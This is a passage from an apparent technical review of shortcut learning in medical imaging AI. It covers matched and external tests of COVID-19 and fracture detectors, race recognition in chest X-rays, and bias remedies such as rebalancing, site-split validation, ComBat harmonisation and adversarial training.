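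A bigger drawback is that the matched patients are unusual. The healthy people in the last row of the table had mostly looked like fracture patients to the hospital, and their average age was 74, compared with 61 for the full test set. The matched AUC therefore shows what the model relies on, but not how well the model would do on the patients who normally come in.

Matching can also remove real medical evidence. A broken hip often leaves the leg shortened and turned outwards. Suppose this posture appears in 80% of patients with fractures and 20% of other patients. A detector that used only the posture would have an AUC of 0.80. Now suppose that staff mark an order as a priority whenever they see the posture. Matching on priority would make the posture equally common in both groups, and the AUC would drop to 0.50 even though the detector had used a genuine sign. The hip-fracture study doesn't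 show that this happened, but it could happen when matching on variables such as priority and symptoms. Matching is safest on variables that the disease can't influence, such as the year or the manufacturer of the only scanner in a department.

A model can also pass a matched test while still relying on a shortcut, because researchers can match patients only on what the hospital recorded. The Mount Sinai team also had to estimate many missing values. For example, a detector could rely on a cue that the hospital didn't record, such as a software update on one scanner.

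### COVID-19 detectors at other hospitals

An external test can catch shortcuts that nobody recorded, since a new hospital usually has different scanners, markers and software. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran such a test on a type of COVID-19 detector that many groups had published early in the pandemic, reporting very high accuracy. According to the team's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

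The team built two datasets. The first, assembled in the usual way, combined 112,120 NIH X-rays, none of them with COVID-19, and 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. Of those 408, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Labeling every image from the second source "COVID-19" would give an AUC above 0.999.

The second dataset was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them. But the positive and negative images still came from different collections. The 96,270 negatives were from PadChest, which covers one hospital, and the 1,596 positives were from several hospitals and a different period.

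The team trained the same kind of network on each dataset and tested it on both. The last column counts the loss from 0.5.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset | Share of the lead over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Valencia only | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

The regional dataset did no better, although its images seemed likely to be much more uniform. The problem was that each diagnosis came from its own collection. For the same reason, a method that makes the network ignore the collection would tend to make it ignore the disease too.

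A model can do worse in an external test without having relied on shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two possible explanations. X-rays in publications probably show COVID-19 more clearly than those of ordinary patients, some of whom have a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. So the team relabelled the Valencia images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of the disease. The AUC of the network trained on these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74. The team also tried simpler models, in case a large network was more prone to shortcuts, and a version that predicted only COVID-19 instead of 15 conditions at once. These alternatives also performed poorly in the external test, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.74.

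### Swapping markers and redrawing X-rays

The external test showed that something the model had learned did not work at other hospitals, but not what it was. To find out, the team took an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, and swapped the metal left and right markers between the two images.

For the negative X-ray, the network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive one, it fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, so plenty of other features in the image, medical or not, still supported a positive prediction. The team also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and this almost never changed the output as much. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in the positive images, and the probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These experiments show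 directly that the network used the cues, but they can't show how much each cue contributed to the AUC, because the numbers come from single examples.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-altering networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. Each network was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real X-rays, so it had to change whatever distinguishes positive X-rays from negative ones. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and written notes, and changed the brightness along the edges of the image.

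The COVID-19 detectors usually gave the altered images the new diagnosis, so the alterations must include most of what the detectors relied on. But they include both the cloudy lungs and the markers, so this experiment can't show which mattered more. It is mainly useful for finding cues to test in a swap experiment, without anyone having to think of them first.

### Shortcuts that travel

A model that passes an external test may still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the view (front to back or back to front) from the X-ray. These networks still had AUCs of 0.949 or higher on the dataset they had not been trained on. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the training and external data, a detector can score better on both by recognising men. *Shortcut learning leads to sex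 bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shortcut based on sex, in photoacoustic imaging.

A cue that is still readable at another hospital helps the model only if it is associated with the disease in the same direction there. The make-up of the two COVID-19 datasets shows that this direction varies.

| | Mixed sources: COVID-19 collection | Mixed sources: other collection | Valencia: COVID-19 collection | Valencia: other collection |
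|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 43% | 43% | 51% |
| Front-to-back view | 26% | 40% | 58% | 5% |
| Average age | 57 | 47 | 61 | 66 |

Men are overrepresented in both COVID-19 collections, so sex is a weak shortcut that works on both datasets. The rule "male means COVID-19" would have an AUC of about 0.54 on either one. The view is a much stronger cue in Valencia, where the rule "front to back means COVID-19" would have an AUC of 0.77. On the mixed dataset, the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A network that learned this rule in Valencia would lose more accuracy in the external test than if the view were uninformative there.

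DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that about half of the performance did not carry over to the external dataset, and that part of the rest came from shortcuts that did, such as shoulder position, which differed in a similar way in both datasets. Their conclusion is plausible, but the reasoning is too simple. A shortcut that reverses in the external data lowers the score there, while one that still works raises it. Nobody measured either effect, so the external AUC of 0.76 could understate or overstate how well the detectors recognize the disease itself.

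Part of the difficulty is that the external test set had the same flaw as the training set, with each diagnosis coming from its own collection. A better external test takes diseased and healthy patients from the same hospital and period. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two COVID-19 detectors on three datasets curated by medical professionals. One detector was trained on COVIDx, a public collection, and the other on a similar number of X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same eight months and were labelled using the same kind of laboratory test.

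| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the three external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Here too, the internal test ranked the wrong detector higher. Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason in the sharpness and contrast of the images. They took normal X-rays from another hospital, made half of them sharper or blurrier than the rest, and trained a network to recognise the difference. This network was trained without any COVID-19 labels, but it separated positive from negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On the three external datasets, both networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these datasets came from the Valencia region, with positives and negatives from the same 11 hospitals. This suggests that the problem with the Valencia images DeGrave's team used came mainly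 from how the team had to pair them.

External tests also need enough diseased patients, and the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana were too few to support firm conclusions. A low score may only mean that the new patients are harder to diagnose. One way to check is to train a second detector on the new hospital's own images, with the sources balanced. If it scores no higher there than the first, the low score is probably due to the patients.

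### Which result supports which conclusion

A matched test can detect reliance on sex or age, which an external test may miss because the same correlations can hold at other hospitals. If the model relies on a scanner trace that nobody recorded, a matched test may miss it, but an external test can detect it. Running the matched test on the external hospital's patients checks for both kinds of reliance, if that hospital has enough patients to match. The table assumes test sets large enough to rule out chance.

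| Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| High internal AUC, no other test | The detector works on data with the same associations | It relies mostly on the source |
| AUC unchanged after matching | It does not depend much on the matched variables | It uses a cue that nobody recorded |
| AUC falls after matching but stays well above 0.5 | It relies partly on the matched variables or on signs linked to them | Some of the lost signal was medical |
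| AUC falls to about 0.5 after matching | It shows no ability to find the disease beyond those variables | A better model could find it, or the matching removed real signs |
| AUC holds at a new hospital | It does not need cues peculiar to the old hospitals | It uses a shortcut that travels, such as sex or positioning |
| AUC falls at a new hospital | Something it learned does not carry over | The patients or the definition of the disease differ |
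| AUC falls at a new hospital, and swapping a marker changes the answers | It uses the marker, which may explain part of the fall | Other cues matter more |
| AUC holds at a new hospital, on patients matched there | It probably detects the disease | It uses a cue that is both unrecorded and common to the hospitals |

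## Deciding whether a pattern belongs to the patient or to the equipment

A network that predicts something no doctor can see in an image may have found a real biological sign. It may also be using traces of the scanner, or of the route that certain patients take through a hospital. High accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, even at a second hospital, because some shortcuts work there too.

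### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee should not show. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. The networks scored 63% for beans and 73% for beer, according to ZME Science.

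*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the team's hospital, Dartmouth Health, attributes the result to the networks' reliance on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers stopped a network from using one cue, it switched to another that it had previously ignored, so their attempts to remove the bias had little success. ZME Science reports that extensively standardising the images did not remove the patterns either.

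A modest difference between clinics is enough to make the clinic a predictor of diet. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 60% of patients avoid beer at one clinic and 30% at the other. A rule that labels everyone at the first clinic an abstainer and everyone at the second a drinker would correctly label 67% of the abstainers and 64% of the drinkers. Its AUC would be 0.65, even though it uses only the clinic to make its predictions.

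Patient characteristics can have the same effect. Men's knees are larger on average, so if more women than men avoid beer, a network can better predict who avoids beer by recognising women. That pattern would belong to the patient but have nothing to do with the effect of beer on knees. Ruling out the equipment therefore isn't enough to establish a new medical sign.

The researchers could be sure something was wrong because the task was absurd. If they had predicted future heart attacks from the same X-rays with the same accuracy, the result might have been mistaken for a discovery. Maps of influential pixels would have done little to prevent that mistake, since the bean predictions also came with maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious.

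### Race in chest X-rays

Race is a harder case because the predictions are far more accurate and nobody has fully explained them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. For Black patients, the networks' AUCs were 0.94 to 0.99 on the collection they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. AUCs were up to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

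The paper's main results include no score for human readers. They rest on the widespread view among radiologists that the task is almost impossible.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations by checking how well each one predicted race without the image:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
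| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Nothing in the first four rows predicts race well enough to account for an AUC of 0.97. But a network trained on data with equal disease rates across the groups reached only 0.75, which fits this conclusion less well. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the main text doesn't discuss it.

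The team then degraded the images. One filter kept only broad shapes, and another kept only fine detail. Networks could still predict race from fine detail alone, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. At a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks' predictions were still somewhat better than chance, but only somewhat. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

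These experiments rule out a signal confined to one spot, such as a marker in the corner, or to fine noise alone, but the signal could still come from the equipment. A scanner's processing can change overall contrast and fine texture across the whole image, and Zech's team found that many separate regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

Networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital still predicted race well, which is better evidence that equipment isn't the explanation. Gichoya and colleagues also argue that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". This is doubtful, because even within one hospital, some patients stand for an X-ray in the radiology department and others have one taken in bed. If race is associated with where patients are X-rayed, the images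 will differ by race for reasons unrelated to anatomy.

### How much comes from the settings

Lotter examined this possibility in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Technical factors such as the view turned out to be major contributors to race recognition, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Lotter also gave each view its own cutoff for a positive diagnosis. This reduced the difference between race groups in underdiagnosis (how often a model misses disease), as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues note in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). Because the cutoffs did not depend on race, this is fairly direct evidence that part of the difference came from the view.

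The view is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had front-to-back X-rays, the view alone would predict group membership with an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require shares of about 97% and 3%.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested the role of scanner settings more strictly. They used only X-rays taken on one make and model of scanner, with the same tube voltage, which affects contrast, and a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the full images distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. Differences in voltage and exposure are therefore very unlikely to be necessary for the prediction. But the images could still differ in how staff positioned the patient or how software processed them afterwards.

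Burns and colleagues also discarded the shapes in the images and kept only a count of the pixels at each grey level. The paper reports that the best classifier predicted race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77 on the pooled data. This figure may be too high, because the classifier's accuracy and AUC appear to be swapped in the paper's table. They are listed as 68.5% and 0.772, while a neural network on the same task has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684. Either way, grey levels contain some information about race, though much less than the full image. They also reflect body build, so this experiment can't show whether that information comes from the patient or from the equipment settings.

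In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, and remained accurate at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, by recognising other characteristics that differ between race groups.

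The chest X-ray results can't simply be attributed to the same cause, because the AUCs at other hospitals were above 0.95. But Gichoya and colleagues go too far in saying that race recognition is not due to imaging-related proxies. Their experiments and Lotter's are compatible if settings supply part of the signal and something still unidentified supplies the rest.

### Does it matter if a model can recognise race?

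One view is that it is harmless for a model to encode an attribute such as race unless it uses that attribute to make a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues agree that the ability to predict race is not in itself the important issue, but they see an enormous risk in deploying any medical imaging model, because networks can recognise race where experts often can't. A third position is that some use of demographics is appropriate. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that when an attribute directly affects disease, as sex affects the risk of breast cancer, a model's reliance on it should match its true causal effect. Race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through poverty, and that link can change from place to place.

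The study by Yang's team at MIT is the main evidence that encoding and unfairness are correlated. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, several training methods and many settings. They froze each model and tested how well a simple classifier could predict age, race or sex from its embeddings. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the models wrongly cleared sick patients in different groups.

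Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations don't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, because the same training choices could have increased both.

Correcting the models worked well at the original hospital. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrective methods closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

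The improvement often did not hold at other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute that Yang and colleagues studied, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between men and women on that dataset, but on the Boston X-rays its rate of wrongly clearing sick patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

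When the team chose models whose embeddings contained the least demographic information, rather than those with the smallest error gaps between groups in the setting where they were trained, the gaps at new hospitals were smaller on average. A method that removes this information during training also did best at new hospitals. This supports treating encoded demographic information as a warning sign, even when a model seems fair in its original setting. However, in the task of recognising normal X-rays, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched reality. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Zhang's advice that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients.

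### Evidence that encoding is not use

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested use more directly, on 230,697 of the Boston X-rays. They took embeddings X from six pretrained networks, none of which had trained on these X-rays, and calculated X̂(a), the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute a. They subtracted it, retrained the disease classifier, and measured

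dependence = AUC with X − AUC with (X − X̂(a))

| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the embeddings | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of the attribute's association with the finding mattered most, explaining about half of the variation in dependence. It was a better guide to dependence than how easily the attribute could be detected.

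Removing race also barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best and worst race groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Some gap would appear by chance even if the models worked equally well for all four groups, because each group's score is imprecise.

The study shows that simple classifiers hardly need a linear signal of race or sex, but it doesn't rule out more complicated uses of that information. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict race from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. The study also used frozen networks, whereas hospitals commonly use models whose layers have all been adjusted to the diagnostic task. Sutariya and Petersen trained such a model and found much less racial information in it, with an AUC of 0.64, though they predicted four racial and ethnic groups and used only one X-ray per patient.

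Part of the disagreement between Kim's team and Yang's comes from what they measured. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make more errors in one of them at a shared cutoff. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve in each group. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the healthy average in group A, the model raises a false alarm for 16% of healthy patients there. If all scores in group B, sick and healthy, are half a standard deviation higher, the false-alarm rate there is 31%, but the AUC is the same.

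Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups. But at one hospital, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, they differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100. The results were similar when the image network had random weights, so these differences can arise even if the network learned nothing about race in earlier training. Scores may be higher in one group because its patients are older, sicker or more often X-rayed in bed.

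The tests had to keep the hospitals separate because pooling them could have made a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. Most of the Black patients (1,567 of 2,082) came from Boston, and most of the Asian patients (1,082 of 1,407) came from Stanford.

### Same patient, two machines

Imaging the same people on two machines is the cleanest way to separate the patient from the equipment. Suppose a network's score is the sum of a part P that depends on the patient, a part M that depends on the machine, and random noise. Subtracting a patient's score on machine B from the score on machine A cancels P:

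score on A − score on B = M(A) − M(B) + noise

If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across patients, their average over 50 patients has a standard error of 0.5/√50, or about 0.07, so a machine effect of 0.3 would be easy to detect. To see whether the network also responds to the patient, researchers can check whether it ranks the 50 patients in a similar order on both machines.

An extra X-ray exposes the patient to radiation, so researchers would look for people who had already been X-rayed on both machines within a short time. They would need some patients who were X-rayed on one machine first and some who were X-rayed on the other first, because if everyone went from the emergency department to a ward, a change in their illness could look like a difference between the machines.

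Gichoya and colleagues came closest to this test with CheXphoto, a set of digitised copies of CheXpert X-rays. Race recognition got worse on the copies but stayed above chance. The signal can therefore survive being recorded again, but it may still not come from the patient, because a copy can also preserve traces of the first machine.

### Same machine, equal settings

When all the patients were scanned on one machine, a network can't use differences between machines to tell groups apart. For the knee networks, this would mean training and testing on X-rays from one clinic, one scanner and one year. The smaller training set could lower the score, so researchers should also train a network on a random sample of the same size from all the clinics. If only the single-scanner network did no better than chance, the beer predictions probably depended on differences between clinics, scanners or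 years.

One machine can still run with different settings, so the next step is to keep only images with the same view, voltage, exposure and processing, as far as the records allow. Researchers should both retrain and test the network on these images. If it performs as well as before, as in the experiment by Burns and colleagues, it doesn't need differences in those settings.

A drop in accuracy after equalising exposure is harder to interpret. Technicians use more exposure for larger patients, so equalising it also makes the patients more alike. The view is just as ambiguous, because it reflects both the imaging technique and how ill the patient is (Yayan, 2026, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*).

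To test whether the organisation of care explains a pattern, researchers can compare patients from the same department who are equally ill. Burns and colleagues partly did this by restricting one test to male inpatients aged 60 to 80 who were imaged with the same scanner model, voltage and range of exposures. The grey-level counts still separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.65 without the restrictions.

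Even a pattern that passes all these checks could come from something nobody recorded, such as a tube in the chest or the way a patient was lying. The case for biology would be much stronger if researchers could identify an anatomical feature and show that altering it changes the prediction, as DeGrave's team showed for metal markers, which are not anatomical. Gichoya and colleagues looked for such a feature in their X-rays but could not isolate one.

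## Preventing and removing the bias

A dataset-level bias requires both a trace of the source in the images and an association between source and diagnosis. Researchers can break the association when they collect the images or choose which ones to train on. Later, they can try to remove the trace from the images, the embeddings or the network. Breaking the association is generally more reliable, because removing the trace requires separating the effects of the disease from those of the equipment, which is sometimes impossible with the available data.

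### Collecting diseased and healthy cases together

The best prevention is to take diseased and healthy cases from the same hospitals, machines and months. The COVID-19 detector that kept its AUC at other hospitals was trained on Henry Ford patients collected this way. Using one hospital isn't enough if its sickest patients all get portable X-rays, so the team should compare the two groups' machines and departments while it can still fill the gaps. It should also record each image's scanner model, software version, settings, view, department and date, because most of the later remedies need these records.

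A large collection from many hospitals can still be biased. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, holds tissue slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone identifies the cancer type. An institution that sent slides of two types of cancer would have two codes. Researchers therefore have to group the codes by institution before they can tell how strongly institution and cancer type are associated.

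Some diseases are so rare that only specialist centres see them, so no hospital can supply both groups in useful numbers. Scanning the same people on every machine is a partial substitute. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes one such dataset, ON-Harmony, with 20 healthy volunteers scanned on six machines. This method measures the differences between machines directly, but it is expensive, and scans of healthy people can't show how the machines differ on diseased tissue.

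### Equalising prevalence

If the images already exist, researchers can choose or weight them so that the disease is equally common at every source. The table shows three ways of doing this for the two skin clinics.

| | Clinic A: cancers / others | Clinic B: cancers / others | Images lost | Cancers left | AUC of "warm tint means cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 200 / 300 | 20 / 480 | 0 | 220 | 0.76 |
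| Drop harmless lesions from B | 200 / 300 | 20 / 30 | 450 | 220 | 0.50 |
| Drop cancers from A | 12 / 300 | 20 / 480 | 188 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Reweight all images | 110 / 390 (weighted) | 110 / 390 (weighted) | 0 | 220 | 0.50 |

All three remove the association. Dropping cancers from clinic A loses fewer images than dropping harmless lesions from clinic B, but it throws away 85% of the cancers, so dropping harmless lesions is usually the better of the two.

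Reweighting keeps every image and multiplies its loss by

w = p(y) / p(y | a)

where p(y) is the share of the whole collection with that diagnosis and p(y | a) is the share at the image's own clinic. A cancer from clinic A gets a weight of 0.22/0.40 = 0.55, and one from clinic B gets 0.22/0.04 = 5.5. One odd photograph among clinic B's 20 cancers therefore counts as much as ten cancers from clinic A. A common formula for the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 73 for the 220 cancers. So reweighting has a cost too, even though no image disappears.

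Balancing has worked better in some experiments than in others. In the pneumonia study, the detector trained with equal prevalence had nearly the same AUC inside and outside its training hospitals. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on Stanford X-rays, chosen so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. On test images with the association reversed, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46. Repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training raised it to 0.84.

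Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) had much less success in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. In their Stanford training data, pneumonia appeared in 2.1% of front-to-back X-rays and 3.9% of back-to-front ones. They had to delete 77,117 X-rays, about 40% of the frontal images, to equalise these rates. The AUC on X-rays from Boston was 0.703 without balancing, 0.689 with balancing and 0.648 with reweighting.

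The strength of the association probably explains much of the difference. Balancing removes a serious problem when the match is 95%, but when the prevalences are 2.1% and 3.9%, the shortcut is weak, and the lost data or uneven weights can easily do more harm than balancing does good.

Balancing works only for recorded variables, and it becomes impractical when there are many of them. Ten scanners, two sexes, four age groups and two views make 160 combinations, each of which must include both diseased and healthy patients.

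Dropping harmless lesions from clinic B's data also distorts the predicted probabilities, because the network learns that 40% of lesions are cancer at every clinic. The true figure at clinic B is 4%, so before anyone uses the network there, the team should divide the predicted odds of cancer by 16, the ratio of the odds at 40% to the odds at 4%.

### Keeping whole sources out of training

Splitting the data by source gives a more realistic estimate of performance, though it doesn't remove the bias. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, using TCGA slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital end up in both the training and the test data. Howard and colleagues instead put all of a hospital's slides into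 one of three parts, trained on two parts and tested on the third. They used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that the share of patients with the feature to be predicted was as equal as possible across the three parts.

The comparison covered 58 features, such as mutations, tumour grade and survival. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average when the test hospitals were new to the network than under ordinary cross-validation. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable at new hospitals.

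| Feature | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as the grade of a kidney tumour, mostly remained accurate. An AUC of 0.417 is worse than guessing, which suggests that some of these figures are noisy. Howard and colleagues warn that results for rare genetic changes may vary by chance.

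Most of the hospital signal seems to come from how the slides were prepared and scanned, though the drop could also reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients. A network could identify the hospital from a slide with an AUC of at least 0.96 for every cancer, while one given only clinical information such as age and tumour stage averaged 0.62.

The procedure needs enough hospitals with a reasonable mix of patients. It produced perfectly even parts for 32 of the 58 features and badly uneven ones for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed. It can also miss a cue that several hospitals share, such as the same scanner. If developers then train a final model on data from all the hospitals, it can still use the shortcuts.

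### Correcting the images

Preprocessing is meant to make images from different sources look alike. For tissue slides, the usual method is stain normalisation. When Howard's team tried several versions, networks could still identify which hospital a slide came from, with an average AUC above 0.85. Normalisation reduced some of the differences in colour but had little effect on those in texture.

Normalisation or random colour changes during training helped somewhat, reducing the share of predictable features that became undetectable at new hospitals from 36% to between 18% and 27%. Howard and colleagues still recommend these methods, but not as a replacement for separating the hospitals.

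Normalisation can also damage the images. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional methods shifted the embeddings of foundation models that were already robust to staining, which suggests that the methods may change more than the colour.

### Harmonising the features

Harmonisation usually works on measurements taken from the images, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex or the numbers in an embedding. The most widely used method is ComBat, which researchers first developed for gene-expression data. For measurement f of patient j at site i, it assumes

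Yᵢⱼf = αf + Xᵢⱼ · βf + γᵢf + δᵢf · εᵢⱼf

Here αf is the overall average, Xᵢⱼ contains recorded facts about the patient, such as age, and βf is their effect. The site adds a shift γᵢf and multiplies the random variation εᵢⱼf by a scale δᵢf. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates a corrected value:

Y*ᵢⱼf = (Yᵢⱼf − αf − Xᵢⱼ · βf − γᵢf) / δᵢf + αf + Xᵢⱼ · βf

ComBat assumes that a site's effects on different measurements follow a common distribution, which makes the estimates steadier for small sites. It still needs patients from every site it corrects, and *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) reports that earlier studies recommended at least 20 to 30 per site. Standard ComBat therefore can't correct the first scan from a new hospital.

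Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to the embeddings in their pathology experiment, which had five levels of association between centre and diagnosis. They tested 48 combinations of model, task and method for combining patches, and averaged accuracy over the five levels for each. ComBat lowered accuracy in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It often raised accuracy on lymph-node slides, by up to 7.8 points, but almost always lowered it on one breast-cancer task, by up to 8.5 points.

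### How harmonisation erases disease

ComBat can introduce bias even when the sites have identical equipment. Suppose two skin clinics use the same camera, and at both clinics a measure of lesion darkness averages 14 for cancers and 10 for other lesions. The overall average is 11.6 at clinic A and 10.16 at clinic B, only because a larger share of clinic A's lesions are cancers. A method that doesn't use the diagnosis treats this gap as a camera effect and shifts both averages to 10.88. Cancers now average 13.28 at clinic A and 14.72 at clinic B, so the correction has created a difference between the clinics.

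It has also reduced the difference between cancers and other lesions in the pooled data, from 4 to about 3.2. When a correction gives every site the same average, the difference that remains is

D · (1 − V²)

where D is the true difference and V is Cramér's V, the measure of association from the pathology experiment. With two sites of equal size, it gives these results:

| Prevalence at A | Prevalence at B | V | Difference left, out of 4 |
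|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 4% | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* describes the same problem in brain scans, where mixing patients with healthy people compresses both groups towards the target site. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) studied how ComBat behaves in such mixtures by creating 240 artificial sites, each with 100 people, 3% to 80% of whom had a disease. The team added known scanner effects to check whether a correction removed the right amount.

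Including the diagnosis in X largely solves the problem in research data, because ComBat then compares cancers with cancers and healthy tissue with healthy tissue. It doesn't work well for a diagnostic tool because, unless δ is 1, the corrected value depends on the patient's diagnosis, which the tool is supposed to predict. Estimating each site's shift and scale from healthy people alone avoids this, if every site has enough of them and the machine affects diseased tissue the same way as healthy tissue.

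Researchers often judge harmonisation by whether a classifier can still identify the site. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* warns that a method can pass this test by removing biological variation along with site effects. It recommends also checking that known relationships remain, such as the thinning of the cortex with age. Another check is to shuffle the diagnoses. If the harmonised data still seem to predict the shuffled diagnoses, the method has introduced a false signal.

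### Training against a readable source

Adversarial training tries to stop a network from using the source while it learns the disease. Janizek and colleagues applied it to the view of a chest X-ray. Their first network gave each X-ray a pneumonia score s. A second, the adversary, tried to predict the view v from that score alone. The team trained the two in turn, and the first network minimised

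−log p(y | x) + λ · log p(v | s)

The first term is the usual loss for the diagnosis. The second term is lowest when the adversary gives the correct view a low probability, and λ sets its weight. By the end of training, the adversary could do no better than guessing.

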